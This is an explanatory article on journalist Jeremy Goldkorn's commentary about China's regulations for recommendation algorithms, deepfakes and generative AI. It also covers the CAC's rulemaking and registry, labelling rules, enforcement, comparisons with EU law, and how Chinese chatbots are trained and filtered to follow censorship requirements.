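# Jeremy Goldkorn on China's Rules for Algorithms, Deepfakes and Generative AI

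## Who is Jeremy Goldkorn, and what do the three regulations require?

Jeremy Goldkorn is an editor and writer from Johannesburg who has spent most of his career covering China. He co-founded the Sinica Podcast, a weekly discussion of Chinese affairs, and from 2016 to 2023 he was editor-in-chief of The China Project, an English-language news site called SupChina until 2022. During his last years there, the Chinese government adopted three sets of binding rules on algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI), first for recommendation algorithms, then for deepfakes, then for chatbots. Goldkorn commented on some of them as they appeared, mostly in short notes to his subscribers.

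Goldkorn moved to China in 1995, according to *Jeremy Goldkorn*, a profile in ChinaFile, the online magazine where he is an editorial fellow. He became managing editor of Beijing's first independent English-language entertainment magazine and later founded Danwei, a website that tracked Chinese media, markets and politics. The Financial Times bought Danwei in 2013, and two years later he moved to Nashville, Tennessee. The China Project said he spent his two decades in China working "as an editor and entrepreneur".

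The Sinica podcast began in 2010. Goldkorn's co-host was Kaiser Kuo, who had worked at the search company Baidu before he left China. The China Project closed in November 2023, according to Table.Media's *‘The atmosphere in the USA is reflexively anti-China’* (2023), and Kuo revived the podcast without it. Goldkorn returned as the guest on the first new episode, *Sinica comes roaring back in the Year of the Dragon*. He later started a podcast with Maria Repnikova, a scholar of Chinese soft power at Georgia State University.

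He is neither a lawyer nor an AI researcher. He wrote about the rules as a journalist and editor, usually on the day they came out, and his known record on them is small:

- 27 August 2021: a signed introduction to the subscribers' newsletter, The China Project's *Editor’s note for Friday, August 27, 2021* (2021), on the draft rules for recommendation algorithms.
- 16 September 2021: remarks on Sinica, in an episode about the "Red New Deal", the site's name for Xi Jinping's campaign of new controls on business, technology and culture. The transcript is The China Project's *Red New Deal or Raw New Deal?*, and the date comes from the listing for Sinica Podcast's *What's the deal with the Red New Deal?* (2021).
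- 11 April 2023: a paragraph on the draft chatbot rules, by Goldkorn (2023), in *Editor’s note for April 11, 2023*, where he mentions that he had talked to the radio show The World about them the same day.
- 13 July 2023: a few sentences on the final chatbot rules, by Goldkorn (2023), in *Editor’s note for July 13, 2023*.
- 22 August 2023: a news article, The China Project's *Beijing issues draft rules for AI prescriptions and telemedicine* (2023), on a city-level proposal to stop AI from prescribing drugs without human supervision. The date follows from TechNode's *Beijing forbids generative AI in online medical prescriptions* (2023), which places the newspaper report that Goldkorn called yesterday's on 21 August.

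The radio interview is the least well-documented item in this list. The summary of that day's programme, The World's *China to rein in AI chat* (2023), covers the Chinese rules without naming Goldkorn, and no recording or transcript has turned up. No comment by him on the deepfake rules has turned up either. Other people's work is also easy to mistake for his. Chang Che wrote SupChina's January 2022 report on the final algorithm rules, as a Hoover Institution reading list shows. The "Jeremy" who discusses the draft chatbot rules in The China Project's *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum* (2023) is Daum, a legal scholar at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center.

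### How the CAC makes its rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, led the drafting of all three texts. Its main job is to control online content. Matt Sheehan (2023) reconstructed the rulemaking process in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The CAC first brings a topic to the Communist Party's leadership. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee issued a plan for legal reform that called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, the first party policy document to do so. With that approval, the CAC writes a draft, often with help from scholars at think tanks attached to other ministries, and publishes it for comment. Other ministries then sign the final version, which gives them a stake in the rules and gives the CAC more help enforcing them.

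The National People's Congress, China's legislature, took no part in making any of the three regulations. Sheehan doubts that Xi Jinping directed them, because state media did not describe him as doing so, as they often do in other fields, and because Sheehan could often trace provisions back to Chinese academics and think tanks. Sheehan says Xi sets the general direction and specialists debate the rest, within political limits that few of them will challenge.

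| Rules | Draft published | Final text published | In force | Issued by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm provisions | 27 August 2021 | 4 January 2022 | 1 March 2022 | CAC, the industry and public security ministries, the market regulator |
| Deep synthesis provisions | 28 January 2022 | 11 December 2022 | 10 January 2023 | CAC, the industry and public security ministries |
| Generative AI measures | 11 April 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | CAC and six other agencies |

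Commentators often date the same regulation differently because the agencies finalize it before they publish it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) approved the algorithm provisions at an internal meeting on 16 November 2021, according to its official text, *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022). Sheehan dates them to 31 December, while Inside Privacy's *China takes the lead on regulating novel technologies* (2022) gives the public release date, 4 January. Sheehan dates the deep synthesis provisions to 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* (2023) notes that they appeared on the CAC's website only on 11 December. The lawyer James Gong's *What You Need to Know About China’s New Generative AI Measures* (2023) dates the generative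 AI measures to 10 July 2023, while Cooley's *China issues measures on generative artificial intelligence services* (2023) gives 13 July.

The public had about a month to comment on each of the two later drafts. The comment period for the chatbot rules ran from 11 April to 10 May 2023, according to Sun and Zeng in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, and the final text was noticeably less demanding than the draft.

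### Which services the rules cover

The algorithm provisions cover more than their name suggests. In the translation that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Article 2 applies them to anyone in mainland China who provides internet information services using algorithms for "individualized pushing", ranking, search filtering, scheduling, or "generation and synthesis". China Justice Observer (2022) gives everyday examples, including a video app choosing the next clip, the delivery platform Meituan setting its workers' tasks and hours, and the travel site Ctrip showing a customer the price of a flight. Sheehan points out that the text never uses the words "artificial intelligence". But "generation and synthesis" is broad enough to cover a chatbot, and the CAC published those words almost eleven months before ChatGPT came out.

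"Deep synthesis" is the official term for making or altering content with AI. Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, popularised it as a blander alternative to "deepfake". The provisions cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site, listed automatic text generation and virtual figures among the targets. As written, they applied to most generative AI, but the CAC judged them inadequate within months. Sheehan gives two reasons: labels are a sensible remedy for fake videos but do little about false statements in a chatbot's answers, and the provisions covered only services that run over the internet.

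The generative AI measures cover many of the same subjects as the two earlier regulations. According to Inside Privacy's *China proposes draft measures to regulate generative AI*, Article 2 of the draft defined generative AI as technology that produces text, pictures, audio, video or code from "algorithms, models, and rules". The draft did not make clear whether companies that sold AI only to other businesses had to comply. Laney Zhang (2023), in *China*, reported for the Law Library of Congress that the final measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, and that Article 20 extends them to services provided to that public from abroad.

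### What companies have to do

All three texts impose a duty to control content, and Sheehan regards control of information as a central goal of each. The algorithm provisions require platforms to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and to have staff intervene in lists of trending topics to match official priorities. The deep synthesis provisions forbid fake news and require content to "adhere to the correct political direction". Article 4(1) of the chatbot draft required generated content to embody the core socialist values, the party's official list of ideals for state and citizen, and banned material that incites subversion or separatism. Irene Zhang (2023), in *China's New AI Regulations*, singled out this article as typical of the CAC. A company whose chatbot produces illegal content must remove it, improve the algorithm and report the matter to the authorities, according to Access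 Partnership's *Access Alert* (2023).

Much of this wording is vague. Under the algorithm provisions, companies must also spread "positive energy", which they cannot measure, so they have a strong incentive to block more than the text requires.

The algorithm provisions give users and workers the strongest protections. Users may switch off personalised recommendations, delete the tags that a platform uses to profile them, and ask for an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests. Platforms may not build algorithms that lead people into addiction or overspending, or use them for excessive price discrimination, which means charging customers different amounts for the same thing based on their data. The provisions also protect gig workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm, a protection that the Carnegie Endowment (2024) counts among the main contents of the rules.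 The drafters added it in response to public anger, after journalists and academics documented how delivery apps pushed riders into dangerous work.

The later regulations offer individuals less. Under the deep synthesis provisions, a platform must prompt its users to get consent from anyone whose personal information they edit, and must conspicuously label synthetic content that might mislead the public. The provisions also require users to register under their real names, which helps victims of deepfakes find out who made them but also helps the police identify other users. The generative AI measures require safeguards against addiction among minors. Their draft already barred discrimination by race or sex. The draft also required output to be "true and accurate", which Sheehan considered an unsolved technical problem for language models.

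The remaining duty is to report to the state. Each regulation requires a company to enter its algorithms in a central registry and assess their security. The algorithm provisions created the registry, and the two later regulations reuse it. Sheehan compares the registry to scaffolding because the CAC could attach new rules to it without building a new procedure each time.

### How a chatbot gets onto the registry

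A hypothetical startup in Hangzhou has built a chatbot that helps students with their homework, and wants anyone with a phone to be able to use it. The measures require a security assessment only from providers that want to serve the public, according to AFD China's *Chinese regulators published rules governing generative AI*. If the startup sold the chatbot only to other companies for their internal use, it could probably avoid most of the requirements described below.

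It therefore has to decide whether the service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", the test for entry in the registry. This means deciding whether the service could sway what people think or bring them together to act. A cautious company would assume that even a homework helper meets the test, because a student can ask it about the Cultural Revolution as easily as about algebra, and thousands of students may get the same answer.

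The startup then does much of the security assessment itself. It examines its system and writes up the results in an "algorithm security self-assessment report". The Chinese word *anquan* means both "security" and "safety", so the title doesn't specify whether the danger is a political scandal, a data leak or harm to a child. Given the duties above, the startup would want to check whether a user can get the model to produce banned political content, where the training text came from, and what stops a fourteen-year-old from talking to it all night.

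The startup then files a form with the registry, explaining how it trained the algorithm, on which datasets, and how it uses the result. Companies register algorithms rather than apps, so if the startup adds a feed of suggested exercises and a filter for abusive messages, each may need its own entry. Sheehan reports that some companies had to complete more than five filings for a single app.

Officials may call the company in to discuss the filing. According to accounts Sheehan cites, the CAC's representatives showed little grasp of the technical details at the first of these meetings, and the companies' staff resorted to metaphors to explain them. He sees this as normal for a regulator still learning its subject. But officials who needed metaphors to understand a ranking algorithm would have struggled to find flaws in it, so the early reviews may not have detected much.

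When the CAC accepts the filing, it publishes only a short version. The first public list, in August 2022, contained 30 algorithms from companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, each with a brief description of its purpose. The Internet Governance Project's *Regulation of algorithmic regulation begins* (2022) found these entries not much different from what Facebook and YouTube already disclosed about their algorithms. The CAC, however, holds more detailed data, such as what went into the homework chatbot, and has the power to intervene.

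The registry's Chinese name literally means "algorithm filing system", which suggests paperwork more than permission. In practice the distinction is less clear, because Sheehan writes that companies must "pass" the self-assessment and that algorithms are "successfully" registered, and a company can presumably fail at either. If a foreign competitor skipped the procedure and served Chinese students from abroad, Article 20 would let the CAC have other bodies take "technical measures" against the service, most obviously blocking it.

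## What did he make of the rules on recommendation algorithms?

Goldkorn approved of much in the draft algorithm provisions, though he saw them as partly a tool of censorship. In his newsletter of 27 August 2021, published by The China Project the day the draft appeared, he called the CAC the most powerful internet regulator in Xi Jinping's China. He saw "a clear concern with political issues" in its new rules and wrote, "Like people, algorithms must be censored." But he also wrote that many of the rules "seem very sensible" and would make sense "in the land of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, and Amazon".

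He quoted a summary of the draft from a Twitter thread by Kendra Schaefer, a tech analyst, rather than arguing for this in detail. She picked out users' rights to opt out and to see and delete their profile keywords, the limits on which keywords companies may collect, and the ban on price discrimination. She also listed bans on showing minors material that leads them to copy unsafe behaviour and on algorithms that impose "brutal work conditions" on ride-hailing and delivery drivers.

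This summary described stronger protections for workers than the draft contained. Article 17, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), required platforms to "establish and perfect" their algorithms for orders, pay and working time, and to protect workers' rights, but it set no limit on hours or delivery speeds.

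Goldkorn also quoted two opinions of Chinese tech regulation. Schaefer thought it was "not simply keeping pace with data regulations in the EU" but had overtaken them. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese technology law at Leiden University, called China "a thought and regulatory leader in many of these fields", though he had "profound (and justified) issues" with many of its solutions.

The newsletter then has two paragraphs on how Western countries could have required political balance on YouTube or Twitter but chose instead to leave tech companies as "unregulated monopolies or oligopolies". The newsletter doesn't mark where Creemers's words end, but these paragraphs are very probably his, because he used the same phrase three weeks later in an interview with Schoenmakers (2021), *How China Wants to Tame Tech's Use of Algorithms*.

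### The Red New Deal

Within two weeks Goldkorn was promoting the name "Red New Deal" for Xi's wider campaign. In *Editor's note for Tuesday, September 7, 2021*, Goldkorn (2021) used it to cover the crackdown and the policies to weaken business titans, reduce inequality and "head off ideological and political challenges to the Communist Party". He asked subscribers what they thought of the phrase. Some other English-language media also used it, according to The Wire China's *Books for the Red New Deal*.

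Goldkorn's site counted at least 17 areas in which regulators were active at once. On the Sinica episode of 16 September, he and Kaiser Kuo ran through the main ones, including the cancelled stock market listing of the payments company Ant, the attack on private tutoring, and a limit of about three hours of gaming a week for minors. Goldkorn mentioned algorithms and AI last, just after China's new Personal Information Protection Law, which he described as similar to the EU's privacy law "but much stronger". He expected the government to use the law "for all its usual purposes, good and bad".

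He then asked listeners to keep in mind both that Xi was a ruthless leader who had neutered or crushed every threat to his own rule and the party's, and that Xi's government was trying to achieve social goods, among them "reining in the power of internet companies" and fair wages for gig workers. He had made the same judgment more briefly on 27 August, and here he applied it to the whole campaign.

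The guests doubted that there was one campaign. Lizzi Lee, an economist turned journalist, argued that any common denominator would be something like "control", which explains little. In her view, the action against Ant concerned monetary control, while the action against the ride-hailing company Didi looked like agencies fighting each other. Many measures had also been delayed a year by the pandemic, so they arrived together. Jude Blanchette, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, was also suspicious of unified theories, but he thought the backlog could not explain the haste and pointed to the party congress due in 2022.

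Goldkorn admitted that Lee had undercut the hosts, who had "premised this whole show" on a connection. He still held to the idea, comparing the measures to the party campaigns of the 1950s, with slogans and many agencies acting at once. He dismissed comparisons with the Cultural Revolution as meaningless.

By 10 November, both guests had moved closer to Goldkorn's view. In the follow-up, The China Project's *An economy reforged* (2021), Lee said she had focused on details and missed the bigger picture on social issues. A party journal had since published a speech in which Xi linked those issues to "common prosperity", his slogan for spreading wealth more evenly. Blanchette now thought the change was as deep as that of 1992, when Deng Xiaoping revived market reform, and that "Red New Deal" was too weak a name for it. He still did not count the Didi case as part of it.

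Lee's first answer fits the algorithm provisions fairly well. The party had called for such rules in 2020, and the clause on workers arose separately from public anger. The wider campaign may explain the rules' speed and political backing. Creemers gave Schoenmakers a similarly mixed account, saying that agencies faced real problems and that none wanted to look idle while the others acted.

Goldkorn was more guarded in October, discussing China's data and privacy laws on Priv8, a podcast from the privacy company Orchid. According to Orchid's write-up, *SupChina's Jeremy Goldkorn on Data Privacy Laws and Political Control in China* (2021), he said many consumers would be happy to see Alibaba and Tencent lose power, and that "in theory" many of the new rules would protect their privacy. But he said the party wanted to decide which data was sensitive, and would "gather as much data as it can"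 in the process. Even well-meant rules would bring "a reassertion of its dominance over economic, social, and political life". He thought it too early to judge the direct effects on consumers.

### Had China gone beyond the West?

Goldkorn made the modest claim that many of the rules would make sense in America. Schaefer's claim was bolder, and others made similarly bold ones. Kyle Freeman, a lawyer at the firm Dezan Shira, told Barrett (2021), in *Beijing's new algorithm laws are a global first*, that the proposals went far beyond the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An opinion piece from the state broadcaster, CGTN (2021), suggested that China's handling of Big Tech "may be the new gold standard".

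The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, covers personal data in general. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) identify the Digital Services Act (DSA) as the EU's closest match to the Chinese rules. The DSA was still a proposal in August 2021. The EU adopted it in October 2022, and its duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023.

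The Chinese right to switch off personalised recommendations took effect in March 2022. Europeans could already object to profiling under the GDPR, but companies had to comply unconditionally only when the profiling was for direct marketing. About a year and a half after China's rule, Article 38 of the DSA required the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling. The United States had no such federal rule in 2021, and American disputes have been about liability instead. *AutoLike* (2025), a paper on auditing social media feeds, describes an appeals court ruling that treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression, which falls outside the legal protection for content that users post.

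An opt-out may matter little if nobody wants it. Toner (2021), in *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations*, found it hard to imagine many people switching off Douyin's feed, since it is the main reason to use the app. Europe has a related weakness, in that audits under the DSA overlook how users experience the controls, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026).

The Chinese rules require a built-in function for seeing and deleting profile keywords. China's advantage was mostly convenience, since Europeans could already request the data a company held on them and, in many cases, have it erased, and Californians had gained similar rights in 2020. Toner pointed out that keywords are only a small part of what Douyin uses, because the app also learns from which videos a person watches and for how long. The final rules were also weaker than the draft. Toner, Creemers and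 Webster (2022) show in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* that users could still choose or delete tags but no longer revise them, and that a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" was dropped.

Schaefer's claim is strongest on price discrimination. Chinese platforms had charged more to repeat customers and to people with expensive phones, and the provisions forbid "unreasonably differentiated treatment" of this kind. EU law requires only disclosure: since May 2022, sellers have had to tell consumers when an automated system has personalised a price. US federal law had no general ban on personalised consumer prices in 2021, and New York's 2025 law also relies on disclosure. How much further China went depends on the meaning of "unreasonably", which the provisions do not define.

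**Delivery workers.** The final Chinese text improved on the draft by naming pay, rest and holidays among the workers' rights that platforms must protect. The European Commission proposed rules on platform work only in December 2021, and the EU adopted them in 2024. But a Spanish law that took effect two weeks before the Chinese draft appeared presumed delivery riders to be employees and made companies explain their algorithms to workers' representatives. In the United States, most app companies classify their drivers as independent contractors, whom federal minimum wage law does not cover.

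Two further differences count against Schaefer's verdict. The Chinese provisions do not cover the government's own algorithms, as Creemers and Toner noted, whereas the GDPR binds most public bodies too. The penalties are also small. The draft capped fines at 30,000 yuan, about $4,600, and the final text raised the cap to 100,000 yuan. These fines do not apply to the clauses on minors, workers and prices, for which Article 32 refers officials to other laws. The DSA allows fines of up to 6 percent of a company's global revenue.

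Judging only by the text of the rules, China was first to adopt a national rule on feeds and went further on prices, but it gave people much less protection against the state. Goldkorn's narrower claim has held up better than Schaefer's, at least in Europe, where legislators later adopted several similar rules.

### Is consumer protection a cover for censorship?

Bundtzen (2022), in *What China's Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally*, accuses China of "hijacking the policy reasoning of digital governance". She argues that the provisions borrow the language of user rights while tightening control over what people see. Users can turn off personalisation, but their remaining choices are still limited to what the party accepts. Officials could also use tags and algorithm logs to monitor the public mood.

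The text partly supports her. Article 14 forbids platforms from manipulating trending lists to influence public opinion, so a company may not skew them for its own purposes, though it must still do so for the party.

The protections may still be genuine. Creemers told Schoenmakers that the state could already intervene in news apps fairly easily, often by telephone, and that the rules mainly gave it a clear legal process. If so, the CAC had little need to use protections for delivery riders as an excuse to intervene.

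The history of the workers' clause supports the same conclusion. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*, trace it to a September 2020 investigation by the magazine Renwu, in which riders described speeding and running red lights to avoid fines for lateness. Meituan responded the day after publication by giving riders eight minutes of "flexible time", and the article drew more than 3 million views on the social network Weibo within a month. In July 2021, a month before the algorithm draft, seven agencies told platforms to stop judging riders by the "strictest algorithm". An employee at one of the two big delivery companies later confirmed that changing these algorithms had become a top engineering priority.

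But when riders tried to organise strikes, police detained them. The government would act on the riders' complaints but would not let them press those complaints collectively, which is close to what Goldkorn meant by his two ideas.

### Enforcement

The CAC has enforced the provisions largely through campaigns. The first ran from April to December 2022 and combined company self-assessments with on-site inspections. A second began in November 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that companies had until the end of the year to inspect themselves, and that officials could then demand improvements by 14 February. Its targets included addictive design, price discrimination, unrealistic delivery times and "information cocoons", feeds that show people only what they already like. Delivery platforms also had to disclose how they estimated times and planned routes, according to China Daily. The provisions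 had covered most of these practices since March 2022, so the second campaign suggests that many companies had changed too little.

Pressure on the platforms then increased. Shen (2026) reported in *中央社会工作部* that the party's Central Social Work Department and other agencies worked on eight major platforms in 2025 and widened the effort to 25, plus local ones, in 2026. In January 2026 the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of banned practices for services such as food delivery, ride-hailing and online travel. By May, 14 platforms had adopted 63 measures and made 139 commitments, according to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026).

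The CAC said in China Daily's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) that platforms had largely ended fines for late deliveries and promised not to vary prices based on customers' browsing history or purchasing power. It also admitted that some companies practised "selective rectification" or refused to make changes before their competitors did.

In July 2026, a delivery app in Suzhou began to stop the clock while riders wait at red lights, addressing a problem that Renwu had described six years earlier. Meituan and two rivals promised to try this in parts of Beijing, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). By the end of July, a separate injury insurance scheme, for which riders pay nothing, had enrolled 34.59 million people. By 10 November, 18 platforms had signed agreements on labour rules and algorithms covering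 more than 25 million workers, according to Liu's Xinhua video report *超2500万人受益！平台劳动规则变了* (2026).

Almost all of this evidence comes from officials, state media or the companies, and much of it is a count of promises. It does not show how often riders still get impossible deadlines, or how many users have switched off a personalised feed. Jessie Zhang (2025) gives a more critical account in an undergraduate thesis at the University of Chicago, based on ethnographies and riders' social media posts. She found that riders were under "pervasive yet covert digital surveillance" and that platforms arranged their labour relations to avoid an employer's responsibilities. Her thesis predates the changes of 2026, so it cannot show whether they helped.

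The government has since proposed stronger protection for gig workers. On 8 October 2026, seven departments published draft rules and opened them to comment for a month, People's Daily Online's *Draft steps to better protect gig workers* (2026) reported. Tang's *China Unveils First Nationwide Labor Rules to Protect Gig Economy Workers* (2026) said the draft would secure minimum pay and rest, and curb arbitrary fines, for drivers and riders who fall outside traditional employment law. Analysts cited in CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) warned that financial pressures and weak enforcement could limit its effect.

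## What did he say about the rules on deepfakes and chatbots?

Goldkorn wrote much less about the deepfake and chatbot rules than about the algorithm provisions, and he mostly reported them without judging them. He gave one clear opinion, in a sentence from July 2023 prompted by a remark by Elon Musk.

### Deepfakes

The draft deep synthesis provisions came out on 28 January 2022, and Goldkorn (2022) included them in a list of stories worth reading in *Editor's note for Friday, January 28, 2022*. He put the heading "Deep fakes are illegal" above a sentence from Reuters and added nothing else. The Reuters report, published by Inquirer as *China issues draft rules for fakes in cyberspace* (2022), described the draft as a further step to crack down on deepfakes and promote socialist values online.

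The heading overstated what the draft would do. Digital Watch's *Chinese authorities propose regulation for deepfakes* reported that the draft set conditions such as consent and labels. People who met those conditions could still make deepfakes. Some deepfakes were already unlawful, because since 2021 China's Civil Code has forbidden digital forgeries that violate a person's rights over their own likeness.

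No comment by Goldkorn on the final provisions has been found. His *Editor's note for January 12, 2023* (Goldkorn, 2023) promoted a podcast episode about TikTok and did not mention the provisions, which had taken effect two days earlier.

### Labels since 2025

China has since issued detailed labelling rules. They took effect on 1 September 2025 and implement the labelling requirements of all three earlier regulations, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*. In an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, a CAC official presented labels as a response to people using AI to fabricate and spread false information.

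AGORA's text of the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) requires two kinds of label. Users can see or hear an explicit label, such as a line of text beside a chatbot's answer, a spoken notice in a recording or a mark on a video's opening screen. An implicit label is stored in the file's metadata, the descriptive information attached to it, and records that AI made the content, which company provided the service, and a reference number. The measures encourage but do not require digital watermarks.

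Platforms must look for these labels. Suppose someone uploads an AI-made video of a flood to Douyin. If the app finds an implicit label, it must tell viewers that the video is AI-generated. If it finds none but the uploader declares that AI made the video, it must tell viewers that the video may be AI-generated. If the uploader says nothing and the app detects other signs of AI, it must mark the video as suspected AI content. In each case the platform adds its own name or code and a reference number to the video's metadata.

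The third check is the hardest, and it has to catch whatever the first two miss. A screenshot or re-recording usually loses the original metadata, and a person trying to deceive others is unlikely to declare that the content is artificial. The measures forbid people from maliciously removing or forging labels, or supplying tools to do so, but a platform can enforce this only if it recognises the content as artificial.

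A company may also give a user who wants one a file without an explicit label, if its service agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling and the company keeps a record for at least six months. The file must still carry the implicit label. Since users must also register under their real names, officials could often trace an unlabelled fake to an account.

By the time the measures took effect, DeepSeek, Douyin and others had introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). Zhipu AI's chatbot Qingyan displayed an "AI-generated" notice and attached a disclaimer to any text that a user copied. These examples don't show how many unlabelled fakes the platforms catch.

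The closest European rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. It requires developers of generative AI to add machine-readable marks to its output, and people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Users must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Obviously artistic or satirical works need only a lighter disclosure. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 50 was to apply from 2 August 2026, eleven months after China's measures took effect. The European Commission later proposed giving systems already on the market more time to add the marks.

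China's measures cover more kinds of companies than Article 50, which puts duties on the companies that build generative systems and on those who use them. The Chinese measures also make platforms inspect what people upload and make app stores check whether an app complies. The Chinese labels identify the service that made a file, which helps to trace it, while Article 50 requires only a mark showing that the content is artificial. European law is more specific about penalties. It sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of global turnover for breaking Article 50, whereas the Chinese measures refer officials to other laws.

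### The chatbot draft

Goldkorn's note of 11 April 2023 covered the draft generative AI measures between items on the prison sentences of two human rights lawyers and Xi Jinping's diplomacy. He summarized the measures in one sentence and offered no opinion on them. He wrote that generative AI must not produce content that subverts the state, and that companies would be responsible for any "illegal content" from their platforms and for problems in the material used to train them.

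The summary is accurate but leaves out half of the rule on content. The draft also required output to embody core socialist values, a requirement Hong Kong Free Press put in the headline of *China seeks to regulate AI technology, demands content reflect core socialist values* (2023). This goes beyond blocking subversive content, because it could affect an answer about marriage or history that nobody would call subversive.

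The draft went further on liability than Goldkorn's wording suggests. Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University and on OpenAI's board, analysed it in DigiChina's *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of specialists' comments. She read Article 5 as making companies responsible for all the content their systems produced, even when another business had built its own app on the model. She expected practical problems because the model's developer would be responsible for mistakes in an app it had not designed.

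The rules on training data were among the newest parts of the draft. Toner noted that the deep synthesis provisions had covered such data only briefly, while Article 7 of the draft required companies to exclude data that infringed intellectual property and to ensure the data's "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Web data rarely comes with a clear copyright status, let alone a guarantee that it is true. Seaton Huang of the Council on Foreign Relations, however, considered the political limits on content consistent with existing policy. Goldkorn's sentence therefore covered a familiar ban and two of the draft's more unusual demands.

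He did not mention the requirement that output be true and accurate. Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, pointed out that the draft never defined truth, and that an incomplete answer can mislead as badly as a false one. This matters most where accuracy and politics conflict. A chatbot that gave a full account of the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 would satisfy the accuracy clause of Article 4 but very probably violate the political one. Companies had much more reason to fear the political violation.

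Goldkorn also discussed the draft that day on The World. The programme's description of what appears to be the segment, *China reining in AI chat, too* (2024), attributes the rules to a fear that AI could undermine "state control", but it is unclear whether the phrase was Goldkorn's.

### The final measures and Elon Musk

When the CAC published the final measures on 13 July, Goldkorn wrote that China was the first country to finalise rules for generative AI. That is fair if it means rules written specifically for generative AI, although the deep synthesis provisions had already covered most of the technology for six months.

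Musk had said the day before that China was interested in joining an international framework for regulating AI. Goldkorn agreed, but he wrote that rules for AI "and the information it produces" that Musk and the CAC could agree on sounded "like my worst nightmare".

He did not explain why. His reference to information suggests he was thinking of control over what people can read, and he was targeting Musk as well as the CAC. The sentence is consistent with his mixed verdict on the algorithm provisions in 2021.

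### From a legal duty to a chatbot's answer

Chinese censors had long blocked websites and searched for forbidden words. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst and DigiChina contributor, argued that this approach would not work for chatbots, because a model writes a new answer to each question and a user can ask about a banned subject without using a banned word. He expected regulators to push companies towards "political alignment", which means building the party's limits into the model.

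A company can do this at several stages. It can start by removing forbidden material from the model's training text. This makes some facts less likely to appear in answers, but the model may still learn about a banned subject from passing references, and the company loses useful text along with the forbidden material.

The company then tunes the trained model to favor some answers over others, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or score several answers to the same question, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. If the raters consistently reward the official position on Taiwan, the model learns to give it, even when its original training data contained other views.

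The company can also add a filter that checks the question before it reaches the model, and another that checks the answer before or while the user reads it. A filter may be a simple list of words or a second AI system that classifies text by meaning, which can catch a paraphrase that a list would miss. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes how both the state and private companies now rely on powerful AI systems for censorship.

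China's national cybersecurity standards committee turned these methods into numerical targets in February 2024. In a technical document, it told companies not to collect training data from any source in which more than 5 percent of the content was illegal or harmful, and to keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. Companies also needed at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. When tested on a sample from each set, the model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the first and could refuse no more than 5 percent of the second.

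The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. To pass, a company therefore had to train its chatbot to answer many political questions acceptably rather than refuse them all, which takes more work than compiling a list of forbidden words.

Early Chinese systems showed signs of these methods. Baidu said it had trained its 2022 image generator, ERNIE-ViLG, on material from around the world, but the generator would not produce pictures of Tiananmen Square or Chinese leaders and rejected words such as "revolution". Freedom House concluded that the developers must have added these restrictions deliberately. If Baidu described the data accurately, training on a censored internet would not fully explain the gaps.

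Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public on 31 August 2023, two weeks after the generative AI measures took effect. Hong Kong Free Press' *Talk about something else* (2023) reported that when the news agency AFP tested the chatbot on taboo subjects, it gave state-approved answers to some questions and refused to answer others. Language Log's *Chatbot censorship in China* quotes the BBC, which asked why Xi was not attending the coming G20 summit and received a link to his official profile. When the BBC asked whether the government's decision to stop publishing youth unemployment figures was a sign of weakness, the chatbot said it did not yet know how to answer.

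Neither of the BBC's questions called for the overthrow of the state, so the restrictions reached well beyond the ban that Goldkorn had summarised. But the reporters chose subjects likely to cause trouble, and they tested one product in its first days. Their results show how Ernie Bot avoided questions but not how often, and they are a poor guide to the models of 2026. Even a careful count of refusals would miss part of the censorship, because it would leave out fluent answers that repeat the official line.

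The government has continued to police AI content after companies release it. Authorities removed nearly 1 million pieces of AI-generated content in three months, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025). That total covers everything they judged illegal or harmful, so it does not show how much was political. Semafor also noted that China blocks Western chatbots, so most users have only domestic ones.

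### AI and prescriptions

Goldkorn's last known piece on Chinese AI rules, written for The China Project in August 2023, reported that Beijing's health commission had drafted rules that would "strictly prohibit" AI from generating online prescriptions without human supervision. Doctors would need at least three years of clinical practice before treating patients online, and both doctors and patients would have to identify themselves. Clinics would have to keep medical records for 15 years, and a new city platform would monitor them.

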